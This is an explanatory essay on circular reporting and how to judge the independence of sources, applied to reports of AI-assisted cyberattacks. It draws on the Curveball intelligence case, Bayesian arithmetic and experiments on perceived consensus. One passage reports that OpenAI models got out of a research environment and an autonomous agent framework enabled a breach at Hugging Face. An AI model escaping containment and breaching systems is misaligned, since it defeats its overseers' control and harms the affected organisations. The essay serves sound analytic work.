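# Circular reporting and source independence in claims about AI-assisted cyberattacks

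## What is circular reporting, and who can see attackers using AI?

Circular reporting, also called false confirmation, occurs when one observation reaches a reader by several routes and the reader mistakes it for several confirmations. Tavlin's *How false news can spread* describes two forms. In one, several publications repeat a false item, and a later writer believes that several parties have verified it. In the other, publication A prints something untrue, publication B reprints it, and A then cites B as the source. Circular reporting can happen without anyone lying, and even when the observation is true. If ten newspapers copy a true report, a reader who counts eleven confirmations instead of one will be more confident than the evidence justifies.

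Circular reporting is an acute problem for claims about hackers using artificial intelligence because so few people can see the evidence. Since early 2024, companies that run AI models have published accounts of criminals and government spies who used those models to write malicious code, draft deceptive emails or break into networks. Two of the best known of these companies, called *providers* here, are OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which runs Claude. A provider holds the logs of what its users typed and what the model answered, and hardly anyone outside the company can inspect them. Partner companies publish alongside the provider, newspapers and government agencies repeat its account, and a year later the account appears in annual reports and databases that cite four or five organizations for it.

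An *origin observation* is the first record of an event by someone with direct access to the evidence. A *relay* passes that observation on without adding evidence, so it doesn't count as another source. *Independent corroboration* comes from a source whose evidence does not derive from the first source and would not share its errors. Whether a source can provide it depends a good deal on its *vantage point*, the kind of data it has access to.

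### How one Iraqi informant came to count as several

The best-documented example is from October 2002, when American intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. They also thought Iraq was making them in mobile plants. Both claims were wrong. President George W. Bush later appointed the WMD Commission to find out why, and its *Case Study* on Iraq (2005) traced the claim about mobile plants almost entirely to one man.

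An informant code-named Curveball presented himself as a chemical engineer. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, cites a CBS News report that he had appeared in a German refugee centre in 1999. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, Germany's intelligence service controlled him and refused to let the Americans question him. It debriefed him itself and passed the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, the branch of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) that collects information from human informants. Between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT sent the other agencies almost 100 reports from him without trying to test him. One of its officials told the WMD Commission that the service had considered itself just a "conduit" and that judging the information was the analysts' job.

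The analysts' wording became more certain as the reports accumulated. In December 2000 they wrote of "credible reporting from a single source" and added that they could not confirm it. By October 2001 CIA analysts judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three biological agents. In September 2002 the CIA director used the words "we know" when speaking to senators.

By then analysts believed that three other informants had corroborated Curveball. Each had supplied one report on the mobile plants. The first, another asylum seeker, retracted his story in 2003. The second came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. The CIA and a foreign service had judged him a fabricator early in 2002, and Defense HUMINT issued a notice saying so in May, but nobody recalled his report, and analysts were using it again by July. The third had described fermentation units on trucks and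 railway cars. The October 2002 estimate attributed the judgement only to "multiple sensitive sources". In January 2003 Bush told Congress that the United States knew of the laboratories "from three Iraqi defectors", a passage reproduced in *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?* on the campaign site Leading to War. The number of defectors may have been correct, but it did not show Congress that almost all the reporting came from one of them.

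Several foreign intelligence services also received Curveball's reports, and at a meeting in 2001 all the services taking part judged the core of his reporting "reliable". A CIA memorandum of December 2002 gave these services' opinions alongside those of the American agencies. One foreign service had reaffirmed its view but declined to give details of any source who might corroborate his claims. Another had told the CIA in April 2002 that parts of his behaviour were typical of fabricators, while officially continuing to support him. The memorandum presented these opinions much as if they were further evidence, although they were all based on the same reports.

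When analysts did have evidence of their own, it tended to be about the wrong point. A CIA officer argued that the supposed corroboration showed only that Curveball had been to the places he described, not that anyone was making weapons there. She also asked whether he could have taken some of his details from open sources. If he had, finding the same details in those sources would confirm nothing. Imagery of one site did test his story directly, because it showed a wall across the path his trailers were supposed to take, but analysts attributed the wall to Iraqi deception.

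The commission's members wrote that a "daily drumbeat" of items in the President's morning briefing gives an impression of confirming evidence even when every item has the same source. Insiders got the same impression. One CIA division chief heard in the autumn of 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator and thought it "no big deal", because he assumed that other streams of reporting existed and could not imagine that Curveball was "it". The CIA formally withdrew the reporting as fabricated in May 2004, more than a year after the invasion.

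A similar case shows how hard it can be to count independent sources, even afterwards. The Los Angeles Times' *Niger Uranium Rumors Wouldn’t Die* (2006) concluded that seemingly separate intelligence reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Niger went back to one set of forged papers, which a former Italian spy had been peddling around Europe. "People didn't realize it was the same bad information coming in different doors," an American official told the newspaper. The British claim may have been an exception, though. The British government maintained that it had more than one source. Lord Butler's official inquiry supported the claim and, as PBS (2004) reported, concluded that it did not rest on the forgeries. But the British would not give the raw intelligence to the CIA, and they told the International Atomic Energy Agency that they could not share it because it came from another government.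 Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the British sources were independent, and readers of many statements about AI-assisted attacks are in the same position.

### What each party to an intrusion can see

An attacker might use a commercial AI model to help him get into a company's mail server. He opens an account with the provider and types instructions, called *prompts*, or has a program send them. The model returns text, such as advice, a script or a draft email. If he has set the model up as an *agent*, meaning that it can operate other software, it also returns *tool calls*, which are structured requests to run a command such as a network scan. Usually, a program on the attacker's own machine runs the command against the target and sends the output back to the model, which then selects the next step.

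The provider's servers receive prompts, tool calls and any output that comes back, while the victim's servers receive connections, commands and files. Only the attacker's computer handles both sets of data, and neither the provider nor the victim can normally examine it.

A claim that "hackers used AI to break into X" contains at least four *component claims* that an analyst can check separately: an intrusion happened, a certain party did it, the attackers used AI, and the AI did a certain share of the work. The table below rates what each vantage point can contribute to checking each component claim. The ratings are rules of thumb for ordinary cases.

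| Vantage point | Data it holds | An intrusion happened | Who did it | AI was used | How much the AI did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Prompts, replies, tool calls, returned output, account and payment data | Weak: the attacker's side only | Partial: account details, language, choice of targets | Strong for its own models | Strong for its own models, blind to work done elsewhere |
| Security firm | Malware samples; telemetry (automatic activity records) from customers' machines and networks | Strong where it has customers | Partial: resemblance to earlier attacks | Rare: needs a trace such as malware that contacts a model | Weak |
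| Victim and incident responders | Server logs, disk images, missing or encrypted data, ransom notes | Strong | Weak to partial | Rare | Weak |
| Government | Intercepted communications, seized machines, reports from all of the above | Strong if victims come forward | Potentially the strongest | Possible if an intercept or seized machine contains prompts | Possible, seldom public |

The entry in the provider's row is weak even though providers' reports often contain a lot of detail about victims. Suppose the log contains returned output indicating that a login succeeded. That output came from the attacker's machine, and the server behind it could be the real target, a decoy set up by a security firm, or a practice system the attacker owned. The model could also have misread the output when it summarised progress for its user. A provider can make a good inference from many such lines, but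 to know whether the mail was stolen, somebody has to ask the people who run the mail server.

Victims can say little about whether an attacker used AI. A script runs the same way whether a model or a person wrote it, and a phishing email has no watermark. Investigators may suspect a model because of the speed of the commands or the style of comments in the code, but ordinary automation is also fast, and people write tidy comments too. One exception is Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, which disclosed in July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent framework had enabled a breach of its production systems. Even then, part of the account came from OpenAI. CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (July 2026)* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, credits OpenAI with reporting that the models were OpenAI's own and had got out of a research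 environment.

Many entries in the same bulletin don't mention AI. Latvia's national response team, CERT.LV, reported that a ransomware group had spent over a week inside the network of the state forestry company and that about 44 gigabytes of stolen data had ended up online. Cisco Talos, a security firm's research arm, described a Russian-speaking group that had been hiding malware in software installers since at least June 2025. Either group could have used a chatbot every day, and the forestry company would still have the same encrypted servers and Talos the same malware samples. The lack of any mention of AI by a victim or security firm is therefore very weak evidence that the attackers didn't use it.

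A provider's logs are usually the best evidence of what a model did in an attack, but they cover only the provider's own models. CERT-EU relays a report by security researchers about a probably China-linked campaign whose operators used both Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the Chinese model DeepSeek. Anthropic could at best see the Claude Code activity. Anyone can download and run DeepSeek's models, so there may be no company with logs of the rest. The logs also omit whatever the attackers did by hand, which matters when a provider estimates what percentage of an operation its model carried out.

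*Attribution*, the judgement of who carried out an attack, nearly always builds on earlier work by others. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had matched a campaign against more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations to a group called Midnight Blizzard. Western intelligence agencies had already attributed that group to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Anthropic judged that the Claude user's activity fitted the known group. The link between the group and the SVR comes from the agencies, so a reader who counts Anthropic as another source for that link is counting the agencies twice.

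Providers do publish some material that others can test. Martin noted that Anthropic's report included *indicators of compromise*, technical traces such as file hashes, domains or network addresses that defenders can look for in their own systems. A hospital that finds one of those addresses in its logs has its own evidence that somebody using that address contacted it, but it has learned nothing new about Claude. The CIA officer's objection about the building in Iraq applies here too.

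Providers can also depend on outside leads. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists intelligence partners and open sources among the places the company gets leads, alongside its own detection tools and enforcement team. Suppose a security firm spots a suspicious server and tells the provider. The provider searches its logs for accounts that connected from there, finds one, and reads its prompts. Both organisations then publish. The provider has added new information about the use of AI, but it may have adopted the firm's opinion about who the attackers are, or the firm may have adopted the provider's. In either case, the two publications are independent on the use of AI but dependent on the attackers' identity, so neither "confirmed" nor "circular" describes the pair as a whole.

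### How one observation multiplies

Joint publication is the most obvious route to circular reporting. When two organisations describe the same attackers on the same day, as Microsoft and OpenAI did in February 2024, each name makes the whole account seem more credible, even the parts for which only one organisation saw the relevant data.

Partner briefings have the same effect after a delay. One organisation tells another what it has found, before or instead of publishing, and the recipient later issues its own document. In February 2002 a foreign service gave the CIA what it said was the text of the Niger uranium deal. A week later the DIA issued a report with a heading stating that Niger had signed an agreement to sell 500 tons a year. According to the Los Angeles Times, the DIA had not assessed whether the information was credible, but its report became a second agency's document on the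 subject and soon reached the Vice President. In the introduction to *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic writes that it shared intelligence from its cases with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". A later warning from one of those partners might be based on a search of its own data or only on the briefing.

Journalists get briefings too, often under embargo, which means several newsrooms receive the material early and agree not to publish before a set time. Their stories then appear together and look like the product of several investigations. A newsroom that missed the briefing can add to this impression by "confirming" the story with the people who gave it. On 8 December 2017, CNN misreported the date of an email and wrongly concluded from it that Donald Trump Jr. had received advance access to WikiLeaks documents. MSNBC and CBS News each announced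 that they had confirmed the story. The Intercept (2020) asked in an opinion piece how several outlets could confirm something that had not happened. This can happen when the second reporter calls the same person, or somebody else who has misread the same email.

News agencies spread a single report across many outlets, mostly while naming its source. Anthropic published its misuse report on 10 September 2026. Reuters covered it, and the Romanian agency Mediafax rewrote the Reuters story. Mediafax's *Hackerii lasă AI-ul să lucreze în locul lor. Avertismentul Anthropic* states that the accusations are Anthropic's and represent the company's position. In Bangladesh, Prothom Alo's *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* adds an interview to the written report, but the interview is one that Anthropic's head of threat intelligence gave to Reuters.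 In Hungary, Népszava's *Orosz hackerek a Claude MI-asszisztensével fokozták Ukrajna elleni támadásaikat* credits the Polish channel TVP World for presenting the report and quotes Microsoft's description of Midnight Blizzard, which in turn relies on the American and British governments. The article therefore names five organisations, but Anthropic is its only source for the claim that this user used Claude against Ukrainian officials.

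Government bulletins carry more authority than newspapers but often have no more evidence. CERT-EU handles this well. Its August 2026 bulletin states at the top that it analysed 363 open-source reports, and a footnote warns that the attributions reflect those reports and not CERT-EU's own stance. The entries repeatedly use the word "reported" and usually name the source. The summary is slightly less careful. One entry says that security researchers "reported" an extortion operation driven by a language model, which had got in through an exposed installation of Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. The summary omits the researchers and says that a threat actor "exploited an exposed Langflow service to deploy agentic ransomware". That may be accurate, but someone who reads only the summary will take a third party's finding as a fact stated by an EU body.

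Knowledge bases can keep a claim in circulation for a long time. MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps a widely used public catalogue of attackers and their methods, which has an entry on the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The entry is only as reliable as its references, yet people cite the entry itself. Corrections also often fail to reach people who use the original claim. The Iraqi exile's story came back into use two months after the notice calling him a fabricator, because the notice and the report were separate documents. A catalogue or a slide deck can likewise keep repeating a claim that has been corrected elsewhere.

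Software now writes some of the reports that repeat other organisations' findings. In March 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published a note summarising a report by Microsoft. To its credit, the association labelled the note as AI-assisted. A summary of this sort includes no direct observation of attackers, and each further round of automatic summarising could drop the words "according to Microsoft".

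In the last route, the originator of a claim treats a repetition of it as independent confirmation. After the invasion of Iraq, coalition troops found two trailers, and in May 2003 the CIA presented them as probable mobile weapons plants and hence as proof of a hidden programme. The trailers were meant to confirm Curveball's story, but he also helped to identify them. When shown photographs, he picked out components that he said were similar to those he had described. The WMD Commission recorded that the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons, concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to make hydrogen. An AI company would be doing the same thing if it cited a government bulletin as outside support when the bulletin's only source was the company's own earlier post.

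### Why organisations share before they publish

It is still reasonable for providers to share findings before publishing them. An attacker's targets need to be warned before the public is told, and the provider may be the first to know who those targets are. Defenders who privately receive the attacker's network addresses can block them while they are still in use. If a provider shared nothing until publication, it would be easier to tell whether other reports were independent, but there would be more victims.

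Secrecy also helps stop the attacker. A criminal who learns that a company is watching his account will open another elsewhere and move his servers before the police can seize them. Police also delay announcements for their own reasons. CERT-EU notes that Spanish police arrested an alleged member of two Russia-linked hacking groups in March and announced the arrest in July 2026.

Confidentiality also separates claims from their origins. Victims may not want to be named, security firms owe their customers discretion, and intelligence services protect informants. Security teams often mark shared documents under the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how far a recipient may pass something on. CERT-EU's bulletin has the label for unrestricted circulation, while the stricter labels confine a document to one organisation or even to the people in the room. These rules are sound, but a recipient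 who may use the information but not name the source has to present it as their own claim. In December 2002, the service that handled Curveball again refused the CIA's request to question him, but agreed that the Americans could use his information in public if they protected the source.

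## How much should a second report raise confidence?

How much a second report should raise confidence depends on how likely it would have been if the claim were false. Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact. The sums are easiest in *odds*, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The rule is then a single multiplication:

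new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the people who broke into a shipping company used an AI model. Before reading anything about the case, he thinks the probability is 20%. Then a source reports that they did. He thinks a source like this would report AI use with probability 0.6 if it had happened, since some real cases go unnoticed, and with probability 0.1 if it hadn't, since people sometimes misread evidence. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.1, or 6, so his odds rise from 0.25 to 1.5, which is a probability of 60%. These figures are invented, and the rest of the section uses the same ones.

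### Conditional independence

Now a second source, just as reliable, reports the same thing. The analyst can multiply by 6 again only if the two reports are *conditionally independent*, meaning that if he already knew whether the claim was true, hearing one report would not change how likely he thought the other was. Conditionally independent reports can still be related, because good sources all tend to report real events, so a report from one makes a report from another more likely. But two reports are not conditionally independent if their sources tend to make the same mistakes, so that when the claim is false, a wrong report from the first makes a wrong report from the second more likely.

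In symbols, with A and B for the two reports and H for the claim, conditional independence requires

P(A and B | H) = P(A | H) × P(B | H)

and the same equation with "not H" in place of H. The vertical bar means "given that".

If the condition holds, two reports give odds of 1.5 × 6 = 9, or 90%, and a third gives odds of 54, or about 98%. A pure relay always repeats the first report, whether the claim is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the analyst should stay at 60%. If he mistakes two relays for independent sources, he will be about 98% confident when he should be 60% confident. Over a hundred such claims, he would be wrong about 40 times instead of the two he expects.

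Mistaking relayed reports for independent ones does more damage when the claim is surprising. Suppose an analyst starts with 2% confidence that an AI model carried out nearly all of a break-in by itself. One report raises that to 11%, two independent reports to 42% and three to 82%. A single source of this quality can't make the claim even moderately likely, so almost all of the analyst's confidence has to come from additional independent reports. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, adds that a witness who testifies to something improbable may lose credibility, but agreement between independent witnesses can "give back" some of it. Relayed reports can't restore credibility this way because they aren't independent.

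### Sources that sometimes copy

Most real sources are neither pure relays nor fully independent. A security firm might check some of what it publishes and take the rest on trust, and the reader usually can't tell which he is looking at. A simple model covers this. With probability *c* the second source copies the first, and otherwise it checks for itself with the same reliability as before. Its likelihood ratio, given that the first source has already reported, is

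(c + (1 − c) × 0.6) / (c + (1 − c) × 0.1)

The top line is the chance that the second source agrees if the claim is true, either by copying the first report, which guarantees agreement, or by checking and confirming the claim. The bottom line is the chance that it agrees if the claim is false.

| Probability of copying (c) | Likelihood ratio of the second report | Confidence after both reports |
|---|---|---|
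| 0 | 6 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 83% |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 69% |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 63% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% |

Even occasional copying makes a second report much weaker evidence. If a source copies one time in ten, its likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 3.4. A good independent check is valuable mainly because it rarely supports a false claim, and copying makes it do so more often. In this example, the source's rate of agreement rises from 10% to 19% when the claim is false, but only from 60% to 64% when it is true.

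The model also implies that a habitual copier's dissent counts as much as an independent source's, and I think analysts could make more use of this. If the second source examines the first report and declines to support it, it must have done its own checking, because a copier would have agreed. The likelihood ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.9 whatever the value of *c*, so the analyst's confidence should drop from 60% to 40%. When a foreign service officially backed Curveball but told the CIA of its doubts, the doubts were much better evidence than the backing, which everyone expected.

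### Can a follower add anything?

Philosophers disagree about whether someone who merely follows another person's opinion can ever add evidence. Alvin Goldman argued in 2001 that if a reader knows two people's opinions are wholly dependent on each other, only one of them should move him. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, discuss his main example, a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes, whether or not it is true. Their agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1. Goldman calls such a disciple a "non-discriminating reflector". Alexandra (2014) explains that anyone who hears a claim from the original speaker and treats hearing it again from the reflector as a further reason is counting the same evidence twice.

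If the disciple repeats 40% of the guru's true claims and 40% of the false ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.4, which is still 1. The same ratio applies to a news site that covers only some of a company's announcements, if it chooses them for their headline appeal and not their accuracy.

Coady (2007) replied in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is "not in general true". His counterexample, as Alves and Posselt describe it, is a weather forecast. People who repeat a forecaster's prediction may know nothing about the weather, but they may know which forecasters have been right before. Their trust is then evidence about the forecaster, and so indirectly about tomorrow's weather.

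In the running example, suppose the first source is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful source reports AI use with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false. For a careless source, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.15. These average to the same 0.6 and 0.1 as before, so one report still raises the analyst's confidence to 60%. A partner company then endorses the report without looking at any evidence, but it knows the source's record and endorses 80% of reports from careful sources and 40% of reports from careless ones. Together, the report and endorsement have a likelihood ratio of 8, which raises the analyst's confidence to 67%. More endorsements of this kind can raise it further, but never above 80%, the level that a single report from a source known to be careful would justify.

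This shows that Coady is right about followers, but Goldman's arithmetic still holds. Goldman's result applies when the partner's endorsement is equally probable whether the claim is true or false. Here, once the first report is in, the probability of endorsement is two thirds if the claim is true and one half if it is false, because true reports come more often from careful sources. The endorsement therefore helps distinguish true claims from false ones, even though the partner judges only the source.

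Jennifer Lackey's 2013 objection concerns how the follower depends on the original source. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, illustrates it with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. Chad's agreement plainly adds something if he double-checked the answer first, and adds less if he only satisfied himself that Beth was good at logic. Lackey calls both kinds of dependence autonomous. She agrees that Chad's answer adds nothing if he merely parroted Beth, but she attributes this to his irrationality, and so sees no need for a general rule against counting dependent opinions.

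Barnett thinks the rule is still needed and proposes a test for when it applies. An opinion is completely dependent on another if anyone who learned the second could have predicted the first with certainty. Alves and Posselt apply this test to a food laboratory. Catarina finds gluten in a pizza, and her colleague Abigail, who didn't examine the sample, agrees with her. Abigail's agreement is new information to a listener who didn't know what she thought of Catarina's work, but one who already knew that she trusted Catarina could have predicted it. He has already taken that trust into account, so the agreement gives him no further reason for confidence. Many companies have long-standing partnerships with AI providers. When one of them supplies an approving quotation for its partner's report, the reader could usually have predicted the approval from the partnership.

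Lackey's reply fits a partner that really checks the claim, while Coady's fits one that vouches for the provider because of its record. But Goldman would also count the checking partner, because he required only that the second person be more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. He allowed that this person could hear the claim from someone else, test it and then accept it, as long as the test could have led them to reject it. The practical question is therefore what the partner did that could have shown the provider was wrong. It may have new evidence if it searched its own customers' machines. If it reread the provider's logs, its agreement adds some support, but a limited amount.

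### Many analysts, one set of logs

Two organisations can reach their own conclusions from the same evidence, which makes their analysis independent but not their data. For example, if an AI provider lets five outside firms examine the same prompts, it gets five independent analyses of one body of data.

Having more analysts read the same logs protects against misreading. Suppose the logs look incriminating in 61% of cases where the claim is true and 5.6% of cases where it is false, a likelihood ratio of 11. The false cases could include a decoy server or a user who invented an intrusion to get the model's help. Suppose also that each analyst reads the logs correctly 95% of the time. One analyst's report then has the usual likelihood ratio of 6 and raises the reader's confidence to 60%. A second analyst who reads the same logs and agrees raises it to about 72%, and a third to 73%, where it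 would stay even if a thousand more agreed. With separate data, two reports would have raised it to 90% and three to about 98%.

The ceiling follows from how the reports come about. The truth of the claim can affect them only through the logs, so

P(reports | H) = sum over all possible logs of P(reports | logs) × P(logs | H)

and the same holds for "not H". The factor P(reports | logs) is identical in both sums, because an analyst who has only the logs can't respond to anything else. Dividing one sum by the other gives a weighted average of the likelihood ratios of the logs that the analysts might have been reading. Perfect agreement between perfect readers settles which logs they were, and leaves the reader with the likelihood ratio of those logs, here 11. It can't leave him with more.

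Barnett's best-known example shows that the same limit applies when people share a method. Dawn judges the sex of a chicken by its head movements, and millions of other people judge it by its strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and everybody applies their method perfectly. Dawn concludes that a certain chicken is female, and the millions conclude that it is male. A bystander should consider the two conclusions equally likely, because the millions have in effect run a single test. Security firms can share a method even when their data differ. If two firms both treat tidy comments in malware as a sign that a model wrote it, a human programmer who writes tidy comments will fool them both.

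Two reports often share some possible sources of error but not others. When the OPERA experiment appeared to measure neutrinos travelling faster than light, a second experiment, ICARUS, tested the result with a different detector but the same beam from CERN. A fault in OPERA's detector couldn't affect ICARUS, but a fault in the beam could have affected both. Likewise, a provider and a security firm may have separate records of an attack but use the same list of network addresses to decide which records belong to it.

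For numerical estimates, such as the percentage of an operation that a model carried out, statisticians have a convenient way to express the loss. If *n* estimates are equally precise and the errors of any two have correlation *ρ*, their average is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which for independent errors shrinks in proportion to *n* but for correlated errors shrinks only until the shared part is left. Ten estimates with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent ones. A thousand would be worth 1.25. If the correlation were 0.2, ten would be worth about 3.6. The correlation has to be that of the errors, which nobody can read off from how closely the estimates agree. Ten newspapers that print the same percentage agree perfectly, and may all be wrong by the same amount.

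### When nobody knows how reliable the source is

In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002), the philosophers of science Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann studied a harder problem, in which the reader has to judge the claim and the reliability of its source at the same time. They compared several ways of dealing with a doubtful instrument, including repeating the measurement, measuring something else the hypothesis predicts, and calibrating the instrument. In their model, a reliable instrument always gives the right answers and an unreliable one gives random ones.

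Under some assumptions, two reports from the same source can raise confidence more than one report from each of two separate sources. Suppose a source has a 20% chance of being reliable and, if unreliable, answers "yes" a fifth of the time regardless of the truth. Two "yes" answers from this source have a likelihood ratio of 7.25, while one "yes" from each of two such sources gives only about 5.1. A source answering at random would seldom say "yes" twice in a row, so the repetition is evidence that the source is reliable.

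The assumption of random error doesn't fit readers who keep hearing the same claim from the same company. A provider that has mistaken a practice system for a real victim will make the same mistake when it looks at the logs again. *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013) replaces the random sources with systematically biased ones and finds that varied evidence regains its advantage. In the example, an unreliable source that sticks to its first answer gives a likelihood ratio of 2.25 however often the reader asks it, while two separate sources still give about 5.1. The article keeps Bovens and Hartmann's qualification that when sources can be independent to different degrees, more independence does not always mean stronger confirmation.

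Odd details can be especially good evidence. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter in Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology*, examines "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, where an unlikely report from several independent witnesses warrants more confidence than a likelier one would. For example, two firms might each report recovering an attack script with the same bizarre misspelling, which they are unlikely to have invented separately. But if one firm had read the other's blog post, that would be enough to explain the match, and the misspelling would show where the second report came from.

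### How much silence counts

The same rule applies when an expected confirmation fails to appear. Silence counts against a claim only to the extent that others could have seen the event and would have said so. Call the probability of both together *v*, and suppose that it is the same whether the claim is true or false. The likelihood ratio of a second source's silence is then

(1 − 0.6v) / (1 − 0.1v)

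If the second source was certain to have the relevant data and to publish what it found, *v* is 1 and its silence lowers the analyst's confidence from 60% to 40%. If *v* is 0.5, his confidence falls to about 53%, and if *v* is 0.05, it falls only to 59%.

For commercial security firms, *v* may often be small. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared the indicators of compromise sold by two leading vendors of threat intelligence (information about attackers). It found almost no overlap between the two vendors' indicators, or between theirs and those in four large open feeds. Even for the 22 groups that both vendors claimed to track, the average overlap was only 2.5% to 4.0%. The few indicators that appeared in both vendors' feeds reached the second an average of a month after the first.

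These percentages aren't estimates of *v*, because two firms can investigate the same intrusion and list different addresses from it. Vendors may therefore overlap more in the intrusions they investigate than in the indicators they list. The data are also at least six years old, and vendors' coverage has probably changed. Still, the study gives good reason not to infer much when one vendor doesn't mention something another has reported, particularly in the first few weeks. Agreement needs checking too, because two vendors with so little evidence in common may not mean the same people when they say they are tracking the same group.

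*Helping hands* (Bouwman and Le Pochat, 2022) examined a volunteer community that shared threat data during the COVID-19 pandemic. Existing abuse-detection systems had already flagged 58.4% of the domains on the community's blocklist when it listed them, but only 25.1% of the domains related to COVID-19. So these systems missed about three quarters of the domains in the new category, at least at first. Attacks using AI models are also a new category, though the proportion may not carry over.

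Outsiders can't easily find out what a vendor can see. Dark Reading's *Research Casts Doubt on Value of Threat Intel Feeds* quotes Bouwman calling this a market with "asymmetric information", in which the sellers know more about the product than the buyers do. To use a firm's silence as evidence, an analyst would need to know whether the firm had customers among the victims, what it collected from them and whether their contracts allowed it to publish.

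Silence from many firms can together lower confidence substantially. If twenty firms each have a *v* of 0.05 and none confirms the claim, multiplying their ratios lowers the analyst's confidence from 60% to about 47%. But this multiplication also requires conditional independence. If all twenty are silent for the same reason, such as having no customers in the country concerned or being asked by the police to wait, the analyst should count their silence only once.

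A firm's statement that it searched and found nothing is much more informative than silence, because readers no longer have to guess whether it looked. They still have to ask what the search could have found, since a search for the attackers' network addresses can reveal little about their use of AI.

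## Do people notice when several sources share one origin?

People usually notice, but most hardly adjust their beliefs. In the best-known experiments, people who read four articles citing one expert were almost as convinced as those who read four articles citing four different experts, even though an article that only repeats the same expert's claim adds no evidence. Participants could say afterwards which experts their articles had cited.

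Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, ran five experiments with 240 participants each, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In the first, participants read invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group of 80 read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group read the same articles, except that the four optimistic ones all cited the same expert. A third group read only one article on each side. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the economy would keep improving.

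The second group's average rating was 13 points above the third's, although both groups had one expert on each side and would have given the same ratings if they had counted experts. The first group's average was 15 points above the third's, and its two-point lead over the second group's could easily have been chance. The pattern was the same among participants who later picked out every expert correctly from a list.

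The table gives the results of all five experiments. Each gain is how many points higher readers of several agreeing articles scored than readers of one article on each side.

| Experiment | Material | Gain, separate sources | Gain, one shared source | Shared gain as a share of separate gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | News articles on Japan's economy | 15 | 13 | 87% |
| 2 | Student essays on a Swedish tax proposal | 12 | 11 | 92% |
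| 3 | As in 1, but participants identified the sources before rating | 14 | 11 | 79% |
| 4 | As in 1, counting only those who had just said that separate sources are more believable | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| 5 | News articles on a bear at a school | 23 | 4 | 17% |

In the second experiment, all the essays on the winning side contained the same six facts, so extra essays gave readers no new arguments. In the third, readers of the shared source were less confident than readers of separate sources once the researchers dropped the highest and lowest fifths of the ratings. A second run gave the same result. Thinking about the sources first may therefore help a little.

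People remember the fourth experiment because participants seemed to ignore a principle they had just endorsed, but I think it is weaker evidence than it looks. Half of the participants had said that separate sources were more believable, which left only about 40 in each group. Among them, the shared source gained six points less than the separate ones, an effect size of 0.30. This means the gap was 0.30 times the typical spread of individual answers (0.2 is usually called small and 0.8 large). An experiment with groups this size would detect a real effect of 0.30 only about a quarter of the time, so these participants may well have discounted the shared source somewhat.

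### When people do discount copies

In the fifth experiment, by contrast, the articles cited students who said that a bear had or hadn't been on their school's campus, and participants gave four articles citing one student little more weight than a single article. Yousif and colleagues suggest that people overlook shared origins mainly when the truth of a claim is hard to know, as with an economic forecast. It may also help that people understand what an eyewitness can add, and can see that four journalists who interview the same student aren't eyewitnesses themselves.

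People also do fairly well when they know exactly what evidence each source had. Whalen, Griffiths and Buchsbaum used a puzzle with a computable right answer in *Sensitivity to Shared Information in Social Learning* (2018). An experimenter fills a bag from one of two urns. Five-sixths of the balls in the red urn are red and the rest are blue, and the blue urn has the reverse. Three informants look at balls from the bag and all say it was filled from the red urn. The participant then sees a blue ball and has to judge how likely it is that the informants are right.

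If the informants sat in separate rooms with a ball each, they probably saw three red balls, and by Bayes' theorem the probability of the red urn is 96%. If they sat at one table and heard each other's answers, the third would have agreed with the first two whatever she drew, so her answer adds no evidence and the probability is 83%. If all three looked at the same ball, the participant has one red ball against one blue, and the probability is 50%. These figures assume that informants always name the likelier urn and follow their own ball in a tie.

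The 123 participants sided with the informants much less when all three had seen the same ball than when they had worked in separate rooms (an effect size of 0.8). Participants did not reliably distinguish between informants who worked in separate rooms and informants who heard each other's answers, but the correct difference was also smaller in that comparison. In a later experiment with 124 people, the third informant disagreed with the other two. Participants sided with the majority less if the dissenter had heard the earlier answers than if she hadn't (an effect size of 0.65). This was correct, because someone who hears two people agree and still contradicts them probably has strong evidence.

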